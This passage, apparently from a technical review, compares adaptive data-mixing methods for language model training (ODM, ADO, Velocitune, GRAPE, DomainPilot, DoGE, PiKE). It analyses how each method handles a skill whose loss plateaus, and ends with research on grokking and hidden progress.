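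ODM also reduces domain C's share while the model is still learning the skill, because C's reward falls as its loss falls from 3.00 to 1.40.

### How strong the preference is

Two features of the formula limit these effects by pulling the shares toward equality. The first is the division by the share in step 3. A loss of 2.0 counts as 40 if the domain's share is 5% and as 200 if it is 1%, which pushes the shares of rare domains up. Standard Exp3 cancels this push on average by counting a machine the gambler does not pull as having paid zero. ODM keeps the old average instead, so the push remains.

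The exploration rate q also multiplies the rewards inside the exponential, so differences in reward matter less as q shrinks. Suppose that 20 of the 22 domains have a loss of 2.0, one has a loss of 3.0 and one has a loss of 1.0. An equal share would be 4.5%. Once the averages have settled, the printed formula gives the high-loss domain about 5.2% at step 1,000 and 4.7% at step 100,000. The low-loss domain gets about 3.9% and then 4.4%. On these numbers, ODM would neither raise nor lower a domain's share by much.

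The shares in the actual experiment did move toward equality. Those of PhilPapers, HackerNews and BookCorpus2, which all started below 1%, grew the most, and those of GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed Central shrank the most. But the loss probably mattered more than the calculation suggests. Pile-CC started with the largest share, 18%, and would have shrunk the most in a simple move toward equal shares, yet it was not among the three that did. Most shares had nearly stabilized by about step 40,000, although GitHub's kept falling until the end.

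### Tests of ODM

Albalak and colleagues trained models of 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of The Pile. ODM started from the default weights and held them fixed for the first 1% of steps. It reached the final validation perplexity of the next best method, a set of DoReMi weights, in 19% fewer steps. Its final perplexity was 2.4% lower than with the DoReMi weights and 4.8% lower than with the default weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the ODM model scored 28.4%, compared with 27.9% for the DoReMi weights and 27.5% for the default weights. All three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

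These averages give equal weight to all 22 domains, which suits a method that moves the mixture toward equal shares. Of the four mixtures compared, ODM had the lowest perplexity on nine domains and the highest on four: Books3, GitHub, OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC. Those four domains had all started with more than an equal share. Of them, GitHub best fits the worry about predictable text.

A newer test shows that ODM does not always harm code. In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the seven-domain SlimPajama dataset. With 6 billion tokens, GitHub loss was 2.70 under ODM and 2.64 under a fixed natural mixture. With 30 billion tokens, it was 2.26 under ODM and 3.16 under the fixed mixture.

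The starting share may explain part of this. GitHub makes up 4.2% of SlimPajama, and an equal split among the seven domains would give each 14.3%, so moving toward equal shares increases the proportion of code. In The Pile, the same move reduces the proportion of code.

The large gap at 30 billion tokens is hard to interpret, however. Liang and colleagues used one random seed, and the two runs had different learning rates. The fixed mixture's losses on GitHub, ArXiv and books were also higher with 30 billion tokens than with 6 billion. More data should not raise the loss, so something other than the mixture probably differed. Their version of ODM also differed from the original by scaling the rewards and keeping the exploration rate at or above 1% in the smaller run and 3% in the larger one.

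### How ADO turns a slope into a share

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, criticize ODM for ignoring irreducible loss, which they expect to leave code and mathematics underrepresented. They propose favoring the domains where one more sample would lower the loss most. To estimate this, they fit a curve to each domain's loss during training:

L̂ᵢ(n) = εᵢ + βᵢ · n^(−αᵢ).

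Here n is the number of samples processed so far, εᵢ the estimated irreducible loss, βᵢ a scale factor and αᵢ the rate of decline. The formula is a power law, like those researchers use to predict the loss of larger models, but ADO uses it only to predict loss in the near future of a single run. ADO first fits the formula at step 5,000 and refits it every 1,000 steps.

The slope of the curve gives the expected fall in loss per sample:

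−dL̂ᵢ/dn = (1/n) · αᵢ · (L̂ᵢ(n) − εᵢ).

The last factor is the reducible loss, which is the predicted loss minus its estimated minimum. A domain with an exponent of 0.3 and a reducible loss of 0.5 scores 0.15, ignoring 1/n, which is the same for every domain. A domain with an exponent of 0.1 and a reducible loss of 1.0 scores 0.10. ADO would favor the first domain, although the second has more left to learn.

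Jiang and colleagues do not use the slope alone, because a domain's loss can fall thanks to data from other domains. If the loss on a domain falls quickly while the model sees almost none of its text, more of that text may not be what helps. They therefore add a credit score, λᵢ, proportional to the square root of the domain's recent share. The recent share is a moving average in which the newest step counts for 10%. The preference for domain i is then

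ρᵢ ∝ μᵢ · λᵢ · αᵢ · (L̂ᵢ(n) − εᵢ),

where μᵢ is the prior, a share chosen before training. In the experiments, the prior was the natural mixture.

Finally, ADO smooths the result by setting the share at each step to 10% of the current preference plus 90% of the average over all earlier steps. It then raises any share below 1% to about 1%. Fitting the curves added only about 20 minutes to a training run of three and a half days.

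### A plateau counts as irreducible loss

ADO's formula cannot represent a loss that stays flat and then drops. A power law falls fastest at first and then more and more slowly, so a curve fitted to a flat stretch can only predict that the loss will stay flat. Jiang and colleagues justify frequent refitting partly by noting that learning curves "usually do not change abruptly". A skill that appears after a plateau is an exception. They did not test such a case, so what follows is an inference from the formula.

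Suppose domain C's loss is flat at 3.00 but would eventually fall to 1.40. Two fits match the flat curve. One sets the irreducible loss to 3.00, which leaves a reducible loss of zero. The other sets the irreducible loss to the correct value of 1.40 and the exponent close to zero, so the remaining 1.60 hardly shrinks. The preference is the exponent times the reducible loss, so it is about zero in both cases, even though the second fit correctly estimates how much the model could still learn.

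A larger prior would not protect a skill whose loss has stopped falling. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving code a higher prior if developers value it for reasoning, and this works while the loss on code is falling. But the prior multiplies a preference that is zero when the loss is flat, so raising the prior then has no effect.

Once the domain starts to lose share, two feedback effects reduce its share further. The credit score falls with the recent share, so a drop from 5% to 1% divides the domain's preference by √5, or about 2.2. The slope probably falls too. In the paper's fitting procedure, n counts samples from all domains, so a domain that supplies half as many of them will usually improve more slowly per sample counted.

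The fitted curve can never rise, because its exponent and scale factor are always positive. This is a further problem if neglecting a domain makes the model forget what it had learned there. The curve would be flat at best, and ADO would not send more data to that domain.

The effect on slowly learned skills also depends on how developers define domains. A slowly learned skill in a large, varied domain still gets data as long as the model is improving on other things in that domain. In a domain built narrowly around one skill, no other improvement offsets a plateau, so ADO's fit fully reflects it. Narrow domains therefore make ADO more likely to give the skill too little data, but they give DoReMi a stronger signal when its reference model has the skill.

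### From a 5% prior to the floor

The published update rule shows how fast the cut can happen. The example is a domain with a 5% prior in a run of 60,000 steps, the length that Jiang and colleagues used. ADO takes over at step 5,000, leaving 55,000 steps. The table compares a domain whose loss is flat from the first fit with one that keeps a 5% preference for 10,000 steps before its loss goes flat. It assumes that the preference is exactly zero while the loss is flat.

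| Steps after the first fit | Flat from the first fit | Flat after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 20,000 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 30,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 45,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first domain reaches the floor in two steps. At step 0, its share is 90% of the prior. The average preference then starts from the first measured value, zero, and the prior no longer contributes.

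The second domain's share declines slowly because the average still includes its early progress. After t steps, the share is 4.5% × 10,000/t, so it reaches 1% after 45,000 steps. Over the last 45,000 steps, the domain gets about a third of the samples that a constant 5% share would have provided. If its loss had gone flat after 20,000 steps, its share would still have been 1.6% at the end of training.

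Late plateaus are therefore much less harmful than early ones under ADO. But the loss on a skill the model has not begun to learn is more likely to plateau early. In practice, the decline would be less abrupt than in the first column, since most losses are still falling somewhat at step 5,000.

The 1% floor guaranteed each domain about 1.25 billion of the 125 billion tokens in the larger run. Eight of The Pile's 22 domains have natural shares below 1%, so even at the floor they get more data than their natural share. PhilPapers gets almost four times as much. The domains at greatest risk are the mid-sized ones, whose natural share is several times the floor. Whether 1% is enough depends on how much exposure a skill needs.

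### Can a domain recover?

Because ADO keeps refitting its curves, a domain can regain its share after its loss starts to fall. The recovery is slow because the long average slows increases in share as well as declines. If the second domain's share in the table had fallen to 1% after 45,000 steps and its preference then jumped to 20%, its share would rise to 3.0% at once and to about 4.7% after another 5,000 steps.

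However, the preference might not jump so quickly, because the first part of a drop could have little effect on the fitted curve. Each fit uses the loss history since step 500, with one point every 10 steps. If a plateau lasts until step 40,000, the fit has about 3,950 points from before the drop and only 100 from the drop's first 1,000 steps. The fit also uses Huber loss, an error measure that limits the influence of outlying points.

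The training runs offer some evidence that a domain's share can recover. In the 1.3-billion-parameter run, GitHub's share fell rapidly at first and then rose gradually toward the end. In the 124-million-parameter run, it was higher at first and later declined. The larger model may have begun to learn something new from code. But the preferences must sum to 1, so GitHub's would also rise if its slope stayed the same while other domains slowed down.

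Böther, Yao and colleagues (2026) did not find the same pattern in *MIXTERA*, where they used their own version of ADO to train models of 1.6 and 3.6 billion parameters on The Pile. The shares of GitHub and ArXiv fell rapidly for both models, and the researchers report no later rise. Shares can therefore recover under ADO's rule, but they don't do so reliably.

The table compares the two signals at each stage of learning a skill.

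| Stage | ODM (raw loss) | ADO (learning speed) |
|---|---|---|
| High, flat loss before learning | Gains share as other losses fall | Falls toward the floor |
| Loss dropping | Loses share | Gains share, with a delay |
| Low, flat loss after learning | Low share | Falls toward the floor |

ODM gives a domain more data before its loss starts to fall, while ADO gives it more once the loss is falling. If the length of the delay depends on how many of the domain's examples the model has seen, ODM will usually shorten it. If the domain is mostly noise, ADO avoids wasting training on it.

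### How well ADO performs

Jiang and colleagues compared average accuracy on seven benchmarks, mostly of common sense, reading and school science.

| Mixture | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ADO | 0.470 | 0.590 |
| Natural | 0.463 | 0.585 |
| ODM | 0.461 | not tested |
| Uniform | 0.457 | 0.557 |
| DoReMi weights | 0.455 | 0.575 |
| Default Pile weights | 0.454 | not tested |

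ADO performed best at both model sizes, but at 1.3 billion parameters it led the natural mixture by only half a percentage point. The natural mixture did better on three of the seven benchmarks. It also had slightly lower validation loss on The Pile, while ADO had lower loss on SlimPajama and on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. Jiang and colleagues point out that few earlier studies had compared their methods with natural weights.

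At 124 million parameters, ADO had a lower validation loss on GitHub code than ODM (1.40 versus 1.54). Jiang and colleagues cite this as evidence that ODM underrepresents predictable text. However, the prior could explain much of the gap, because ADO started from GitHub's natural share of 12.3%, while ODM tends to move toward an equal share of 4.5%.

Böther and colleagues found larger gains from ADO. Their benchmarks overlapped with the original seven, and ADO beat or tied the natural mixture on every one. Averaging their published scores gives 48.2% for ADO and 46.0% for the natural mixture at 1.6 billion parameters, and 50.7% and 48.6% at 3.6 billion. They could not determine why their results were better than the original ones. Unlike in the original experiments, they began fitting curves at step 1,000 and updated the mixture less often.

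These results suggest that favoring fast learning is a reasonable strategy for general ability. They show little about slowly learned skills, because none of the benchmarks tests code or advanced mathematics and neither team tracked a skill through a plateau.

### Learning progress in earlier work

The idea of training where progress is fastest predates large language models and comes from curriculum learning, which orders a model's training material. In 2017, Graves and others used a bandit algorithm to choose among training tasks, with rewards based on learning progress instead of the level of the loss. In teacher-student curriculum learning, from the same year, a "teacher" program picks tasks by the slope of the student model's learning curve.

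The teacher uses the absolute value of the slope, so a task also gets more practice when performance on it worsens. This helps with forgetting, which ADO's fitted curve does not. It does not help on a plateau, where the slope is zero.

The way a method converts slopes into shares also affects how much data a domain on a plateau receives. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the teacher-student method to reinforcement learning on mathematics, logic and science problems with checkable answers. It made each domain's share proportional to exp(|s|), where s is the recent slope of the domain's reward, and set a floor of 5%. A slope of zero gives exp(0) = 1, so a domain on a plateau keeps a substantial share unless another domain's slope is large. ADO multiplies by the slope directly, so a domain with zero slope receives only ADO's minimum share.

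In 12 matched runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, neither the teacher-student mixture nor two other adaptive mixtures clearly improved on a fixed equal mixture. The mixtures' average scores differed by at most 0.61 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning had improved accuracy by 7.76 points. The shares may have stayed close to equal throughout because slopes are small when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

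Jiang and colleagues argue that good curricula exist but are hard to find. For a logistic regression and a small neural network, they searched for the best order in which to present a fixed set of examples once each. The orders they found worked much better than random ones, even when training restarted from new initial parameters. But the search needed far more computation than the training itself, so it isn't practical for a language model.

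The search also favored early progress because it minimized the training loss summed over every step. An order that lowered the loss sooner scored better than one that reached the same final loss later. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice at one step may not be the best in the long run. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits (2026)* identifies the same weakness in bandit methods for pretraining, most of which use short-term rewards such as loss. It describes linking those rewards to long-term generalization as an open problem.

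## Signals that favour lagging domains, and signals from gradients

ADO gives more text to the domains where the model improves fastest, while Velocitune and GRAPE favour the domains that are furthest behind or improving least. Favouring lagging domains should help a slowly learned skill, because a plateau then brings more data. But a domain can also lag because its text is noisy or the model is too small to learn it, and then the extra data is wasted. DoGE and PiKE use the gradient of the loss instead of its level or history, and the gradient may be close to zero on a plateau.

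### Velocitune and the distance to a target

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Velocitune*, adjust the mixture during continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model further on specialized text. Every 150 steps, they measure the validation loss ℓᵢ on each domain and calculate

Vᵢ = (ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ,target) / (ℓᵢ,initial − ℓᵢ,target).

Despite its name, the learning velocity V is the fraction of the distance to the target loss still to be covered, so a high value means slow progress. V is 1 when the loss has not moved and 0 when it has reached its target, and the program clips values outside that range. The program then multiplies each domain's weight by exp(Vᵢ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

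To set the target, Luo and colleagues first do a trial run with the default mixture on a little over half of the data. They then fit a scaling law to each domain's loss at several checkpoints and extend the curve to forecast the loss after training on the full dataset.

Sheared LLaMA's rule also compares the current loss with a predicted one, but it uses the gap itself. Dividing the gap by the whole distance, as V does, can help a skill that affects few tokens. Suppose a domain's loss should fall from 2.00 to 1.90, and 0.04 of that fall depends on a skill the model has not learned. Once the model has learned the rest, the gap is only 0.04, but V is 0.4. One update then multiplies the domain's weight by 1.49 using V, compared with 1.04 using the gap.

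Luo and colleagues compared the two rules by training Llama-3 8B on text about computer systems, using the same predicted targets for both. When they then asked the models for system commands, accuracy on questions about NVIDIA tools was 62.0% with Velocitune, 57.1% with the default mixture and 45.9% with Sheared LLaMA's rule. The test has only 205 questions, so Velocitune's lead over the default mixture is ten questions.

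For CodeLlama 7B trained on mostly mathematical text, replacing the default mixture with Velocitune's raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 35.9% on mathematics and from 35.5% to 39.3% on code. The whole gain on code came from one of the two code benchmarks. A fixed mixture with Velocitune's average weights reached 36.6% on both mathematics and code, so the order of the data may have mattered for code.

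### What a wrong target does

How Velocitune treats a plateau depends on the forecast. Suppose that continued training in the earlier example runs from step 10,000 to step 80,000. Domains B and C both start at a loss of 3.40 and are at 3.00 at step 40,000.

| Domain | Target loss | V at step 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C: skill not yet begun | 1.40, the true final loss | 0.80 |
| C: skill not yet begun | 3.00, a forecast made on the plateau | 0 |
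| B: noise | 3.00, the true final loss | 0 |
| B: noise | 2.80, a forecast that is slightly too low | 0.33 |

Velocitune rightly gives more data to C and less to B when its targets are correct, but does the reverse with the two wrong targets. The error in C's target is quite likely, because a trial run on half of the data could end before the drop.

The experiments did not test this. Luo and colleagues forecast the final losses from the first half of training with an average error below 0.003, so no domain's average loss seems to have dropped late and unexpectedly.

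Even with a correct target, the update can give one domain too much data. If C has a V of 0.80 and two other domains have a V of 0, C's weight rises from 33% to 53% after one update and to 96% after five, which take only 750 steps. The other domains would regain weight if their losses rose, but C would keep a high V until its plateau ended. The published update has no cap or weight floor.

Luo and colleagues also removed the target and used the current loss divided by the initial loss, which amounts to assuming that every loss can fall to zero. The weight of the general-language domain rose to nearly 1, and the other weights fell to nearly 0. Average accuracy was 4.1 points below the default mixture on mathematics and 0.5 points below on code. CodeLlama probably had little left to learn about general language, so the loss in that domain stayed close to its starting value and the rule always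 counted it as lagging.

### GRAPE and the slowest tasks

*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) separates the target tasks, which the model should get better at, from the usual training domains. Each task has a weight z, and each domain has a weight w. GRAPE raises the weights of the tasks that improve least, then raises the weights of the domains that help those tasks.

It measures improvement relative to the current loss:

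rₙ = (ℓₙ before a step − ℓₙ after it) / ℓₙ before it.

Falls in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 and from 4.0 to 3.8 both count as 5%. When Fan and colleagues tried the absolute fall instead, the method favored easier tasks.

In practice, GRAPE estimates this improvement from gradients. A gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each of the model's parameters. If the gradients of two losses have a positive inner product, written ⟨ , ⟩, a small training step on one also lowers the other. The updates, before rescaling, are

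- task weights: zₙ ← zₙ · exp(−c · ⟨∇ log ℓₙ, d⟩)
- domain weights: wₖ ← wₖ · exp(c′ · Σₙ zₙ ⟨∇ log ℓₙ, gₖ⟩)

Here d is the gradient on the current training mixture, gₖ is the gradient on domain k, and c and c′ are positive constants. ∇ log ℓₙ is the task's gradient divided by its loss.

In the main experiment, Fan and colleagues used ClimbLab, a text collection divided into 20 topic clusters, with six reasoning benchmarks as targets. They updated both sets of weights every 100 steps. The table shows average accuracy with five worked examples in each prompt.

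| Mixture | 125 million parameters, 1.6 billion tokens | 0.7 billion parameters, 7.8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | 44.16% | 49.56% |
| DoGE | 42.45% | 48.72% |
| Uniform | 40.89% | 48.11% |

The larger GRAPE model matched the uniform model's accuracy with about 40% fewer tokens. Fan and colleagues also tested 12 other sets of target tasks, and GRAPE had a lower average loss than DoGE and the uniform mixture on all of them.

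A second experiment used Wikipedia text in six widely used languages to improve predictions in eight others. GRAPE had the lowest loss on all eight. Turkish, which is unrelated to the six training languages, kept a high task weight throughout, and GRAPE responded by raising the weights of German and French. A target that always lags therefore need not ruin results on the others, at least when training on the available text still helps it.

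### GRAPE on a plateau

When a task is on a plateau, its task weight rises. Its improvement is about zero, so its multiplier is about exp(0) = 1, while the multipliers of improving tasks are below 1. If three tasks start with equal weights and their exponents are −0.2, −0.2 and 0 at each update, the third task has 79% of the task weight after ten updates.

The choice of domains is less certain. The plateaued task contributes zₙ times an inner product to the domain update, so a large zₙ has little effect if the inner product is almost zero. The outcome depends on why the loss is flat.

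A task may improve slowly because the model gets too little data from a domain it could learn from. The task's gradient is then large, but the current mixture does not move the model in that direction. The gradient of the domain that teaches the skill aligns strongly with the task's gradient, so GRAPE raises that domain's weight. A task may also improve slowly because the model is stuck and even the right text produces only a small gradient. GRAPE then correctly identifies the task as slow but gets almost no information about which domain would help.

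To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that, before multiplication by the task weights, web text contributes 0.30 to the domain exponent through an improving task and nothing through the plateaued task. The domain that teaches the skill contributes 0.02 through the plateaued task and nothing through the improving one.

| Weight of the plateaued task | Exponent for web text | Exponent for the skill's domain |
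|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| 94% | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The skill's domain loses weight to web text until the plateaued task has about 94% of the task weight. GRAPE can reach that point because its update doesn't cap task weights. But the domain then recovers slowly, since its weight grows by at most 2% per update and so takes at least 35 updates, or 3,500 steps, to double. Random variation between batches could also easily obscure a value of 0.02.

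Fan and colleagues prove that GRAPE converges, assuming strong convexity, which they acknowledge does not hold for language models. In a strongly convex problem, a gradient can be small only near the minimum. The assumption therefore rules out plateaus, so the proof does not show how GRAPE behaves on them.

A method that favours slow tasks cannot protect a skill if the loss used to measure progress doesn't reflect that skill, and LogiQA may be an example. This benchmark tests logical reasoning with four answer options, so guessing gives 25%. The larger GRAPE model scored 28.58% and the uniform model 28.57%, yet LogiQA's task weight stayed low throughout training. Fan and colleagues suggest that such tasks may be easier to learn or may benefit from training for the other tasks. However, the scores suggest the model had barely learned the skill. Its loss on the task's text could have fallen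 for other reasons, such as getting used to the style of the questions.

### Slow or unlearnable?

Methods that favor slow domains risk training more on text the model cannot learn from. *DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) lists four possible causes of a high loss on a training sample: noise, difficult content, new and valuable information, and the instability of an average over very few tokens. A single loss value is not enough to tell which cause applies.

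Zhang averages the loss over thousands of tokens from each domain. This removes most of the instability caused by short texts and keeps a few noisy samples from mattering much. But if most of a domain is noisy or too hard for the model, its average loss is still high.

DomainPilot fits the same kind of power law as ADO, with irreducible loss b and rate of decline α, but uses it in almost the opposite way. With L as the current loss, each domain's weight is multiplied by

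scoreᵢ = (bᵢ / min b) · (max α / αᵢ) · (Lᵢ − bᵢ) / max(L − b),

and the weights are then rescaled. The second factor favors domains that improve slowly, and the third favors those with more left to learn. The first favors domains with a high irreducible loss, because Zhang reasons that harder domains need more data. This is hard to justify, since more data cannot remove irreducible loss.

ADO gives domain C almost no preference under either of the two curves that fit C's plateau, but DomainPilot's score for C depends on the curve. The score is zero if the irreducible loss is 3.00. It is about 70 if the irreducible loss is 1.40 and the rate of decline is 0.01, assuming that the lowest irreducible loss in the mixture is 0.60, the fastest rate of decline is 0.3 and C has the most left to learn.

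Zhang tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on eight domains. The new mixture gave 25% more weight to tool use, 15% more to software engineering, 12% more to science and 8% less to chat. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 27.0% on a code benchmark and from 54.5% to 58.1% on a tool-use benchmark. The published table of fits covers only five of the eight domains and omits safety data.

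The fits are poor, explaining between 18% and 64% of the variation in the losses. In four of the five domains, including the three that gained weight, the declining part of the curve starts below 10⁻¹⁰. If those values are correct, the fitted curves are flat lines and their rates of decline mean almost nothing. The benchmark gains therefore support the new mixture more than they support the score that produced it.

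Model size also makes these signals harder to interpret, because text that is too hard for a small model looks the same as noise. In the GRAPE experiments, the 0.7-billion-parameter model's task weights concentrated on a single hard task late in training, while the smaller model's stayed more spread out. Fan and colleagues think the larger model may be more sensitive to conflicts between tasks. Another possibility is that the other tasks kept improving while the hard one did not. The task weights cannot show whether more data would eventually have helped.

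Noise affects the two methods differently. Under Velocitune, a noisy domain whose target is too low takes up training tokens. Under GRAPE, a noisy task takes up task weight. Its gradient is close to zero on average, so it does not pull the mixture toward any domain, but it weakens the influence of the other tasks and so slows changes to the domain weights.

### DoGE and gradient alignment

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, choose a fixed mixture with a proxy model but need no reference model. At each step, they ask how much a small training step on each domain would lower the total loss across all domains. The score for domain j is

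Wⱼ = ⟨∇ℓⱼ, Σ ∇ℓᵢ⟩ = ⟨∇ℓⱼ, Σ over i ≠ j of ∇ℓᵢ⟩ + ‖∇ℓⱼ‖².

The first term on the right measures how much the domain helps the others, and the second is the squared size of its own gradient. The program multiplies each domain's weight by the exponential of a constant times Wⱼ. As in DoReMi, the final mixture is the average of the weights over the proxy model's training run.

If a domain's gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size without changing direction, the first term of its score falls to a tenth and the second to a hundredth, so the domain loses weight to domains with larger scores. Fan and colleagues interpret a large gradient as a sign that the model has not learned the domain enough. That is reasonable while the loss is falling, but a stuck model can have a small gradient and still have a lot to learn.

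A noisy gradient has less effect on the average. DoGE estimates the sum of the gradients from a separate batch, so random errors in the two estimates are independent and raise the score about as often as they lower it. Noise makes the weight fluctuate more but does not by itself make it rise.

Alignment captures useful transfer between domains. In one test, DoGE weighted six domains to improve predictions on the web collection C4 without training on it. The resulting perplexity on C4 was 64.0, compared with 89.6 for equal shares of the six domains and 70.7 for equal shares that included C4. A skill on a plateau could therefore keep some support from related domains if their text helps it.

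In the main test, Fan and colleagues used an 82-million-parameter proxy to choose a SlimPajama mixture for a 684-million-parameter model. Average perplexity was 15.8 with DoGE and 16.5 with uniform weights. GitHub received a low weight, and its perplexity rose slightly, from 3.94 to 4.11. The mixture hardly changed when the proxy had 60 or 124 million parameters. DoGE is therefore more stable than DoReMi, but proxies this similar in size could all be on the same plateau.

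*Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (Fan, Grangier and Ablin, 2024) presents a later version that works during the large model's own training. It raises the weights of domains whose gradients align with the gradient on a small set of target examples. If the loss on the target set has plateaued and its gradient is near zero, each domain's weight is multiplied by a number close to 1, so the mixture stays roughly the same. This could be good or bad for the skill.

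### PiKE and gradient noise

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, start from the observation that domains rarely conflict when a large language model trains on them together. Across six languages, the cosine similarity between gradients seldom fell below −0.1. They therefore ignore alignment and use the size and variance of each domain's gradient:

wₖ ← wₖ · exp(a · ‖∇Lₖ‖² − (s / 2b) · σₖ²).

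Here σₖ² is the variance of the gradient across samples, b is the batch size, and a and s are adjustable constants. A large gradient suggests a large drop in loss, while high variance makes each step less reliable.

On a plateau with a small gradient, the gradient term in the exponent almost disappears, but the variance penalty remains. Suppose two domains start with equal weights and each have a penalty of 0.10, but their gradient terms are 0.50 and 0.05. If these values stay constant, the second domain's weight falls to 1.1% after ten updates. A noisier gradient would make it fall further. However, noise also inflates the measured size of a gradient estimated from a small batch, which would offset part of the penalty.

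Li and colleagues prove that an idealized version of PiKE eventually reaches a point where the gradient of every domain's loss is small. This does not guarantee that the model has learned every domain, because gradients are also small on a plateau.

Their experiments include a domain that fell behind. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on English, Hindi and German, and measured perplexity on each language.

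| Mixture | English | Hindi | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 |
| PiKE | 9.49 | 5.32 | 13.87 |
| Fair-PiKE, τ = 1 | 11.12 | 4.46 | 9.31 |
| Fair-PiKE, τ = 5 | 10.02 | 6.30 | 8.94 |

PiKE improved English at the expense of the other two languages, especially German. Equal shares gave a much lower perplexity on German than PiKE did, so German was clearly learnable. PiKE still had a higher average accuracy on a common-sense benchmark in the three languages (28.7%, compared with 27.5% for equal shares), so the average did not show the loss in German. Li and colleagues did not report whether German was on a plateau.

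Fair-PiKE addresses this by giving more importance to domains with higher losses, and the parameter τ sets how strongly. With τ = 5, German did better than with equal shares, but Hindi did worse. On a plateau, Fair-PiKE has the same weakness as GRAPE's task weights. Multiplying a loss by a larger factor also multiplies its gradient, but a zero gradient stays zero. The variance is multiplied by the square of the factor, so the penalty could increase.

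### How each signal treats a plateau

The table compares a domain stuck on a high plateau with one that is mostly noise. The entries apply when the gradient on the plateau is small and other domains are still improving. They are inferred from the update rules, because none of these papers tracked a known skill through a plateau.

| Method | Signal | Weight of a domain on a plateau | Weight of a noisy domain |
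|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Excess loss | Depends on whether the reference model got past the plateau | Falls |
| Sheared LLaMA | Gap to a predicted loss | Depends on the prediction | Falls if the prediction is right |
| ODM | Raw loss | Rises | Rises |
| ADO | Learning speed | Falls to the weight floor | Falls to the weight floor |
| Velocitune | Fraction of the distance to a target loss | Depends on the predicted target | Falls if the target is right |
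| GRAPE | Relative improvement on tasks, then gradient alignment | Task weight rises; domain weight depends on alignment | Task weight rises; domain weight usually falls |
| DomainPilot | Fitted irreducible loss, rate of decline and remaining loss | Depends on which curve the fit selects | Depends on which curve the fit selects |
| DoGE | Gradient alignment and size | Falls, unless its small gradient aligns unusually well with the others | Falls |
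| Dynamic Gradient Alignment | Alignment with target examples | Depends on the target set's gradient; stays about the same if that is near zero | Falls if the target set's gradient is informative |
| PiKE | Gradient size and variance | Falls | Falls |

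## What a smaller share does to a skill on a plateau

Several mixing methods reduce a domain's share when its loss stops falling. The harm this does depends on what happens during the plateau. If the model is making progress that the loss doesn't show, a smaller share may slow that progress. If the plateau ends only after the model has seen enough of the domain's text, a smaller share also makes the plateau longer. Controlled experiments, mostly on small models and artificial data, have found evidence of both.

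### Progress that the loss does not show

Grokking, the best-known kind of late learning, is when a network fits its training examples early but learns the general rule behind them much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. For division, they trained on half of the table and tested on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000, but test accuracy improved very little before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

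The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. For another operation, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, each one-point reduction in that percentage lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. At that rate, a five-point reduction would make the wait five to eight times as long.

During grokking, training loss is low while validation loss is still high. In the division experiment, validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, although the network had already fitted the training examples. A mixing method that uses training loss, such as ODM, would treat the division table as learned, while a method that compares validation loss with a good target would treat it as far behind. The choice of loss matters most for small domains that the model sees many times, because the two losses fall together when there are enough different examples.

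Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined what happens inside a network during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs, and worked out its algorithm from the finished weights. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the rotations and reads off the sum. Knowing this, they could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of the algorithm was already there. They found three phases, measured in epochs (passes over the training data):

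- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network memorized the training pairs and did not use the rotations.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The rotation algorithm developed gradually, while training and test loss both stayed flat.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights toward zero, removed the memorized answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

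One of the measures Nanda and colleagues used was the training loss after deleting the rotation components from the network's output. This loss rose throughout circuit formation because the network relied increasingly on those components. A mixing method could not use this measure during a first training run, since computing it requires knowing the finished algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that measures of this kind typically come from analyzing the completed mechanism. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the drop would come.

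The same review describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, which differ in how efficient they are under weight decay. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorizing when it continues training on too little data. Cutting the data could therefore also harm a skill the model has already learned.

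Grokking involves repeated examples, but plateaus also occur when every example is new. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to find which k positions matter, and with n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible choices. A guess with only two of the three positions right does no better than chance, so partial knowledge does not reduce the error.

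Most of the network types tested showed no visible progress for a long time, and then their error fell rapidly. Random search could produce such a curve, but some runs would then succeed early by luck, and none did in a million trials. The waiting time also depended mainly on the network's starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. During the plateau, the weights' distance from their starting values grew steadily, in a way that differed from training on pure noise. In this task, that distance can therefore distinguish a plateau from training on noise, even though the loss cannot.

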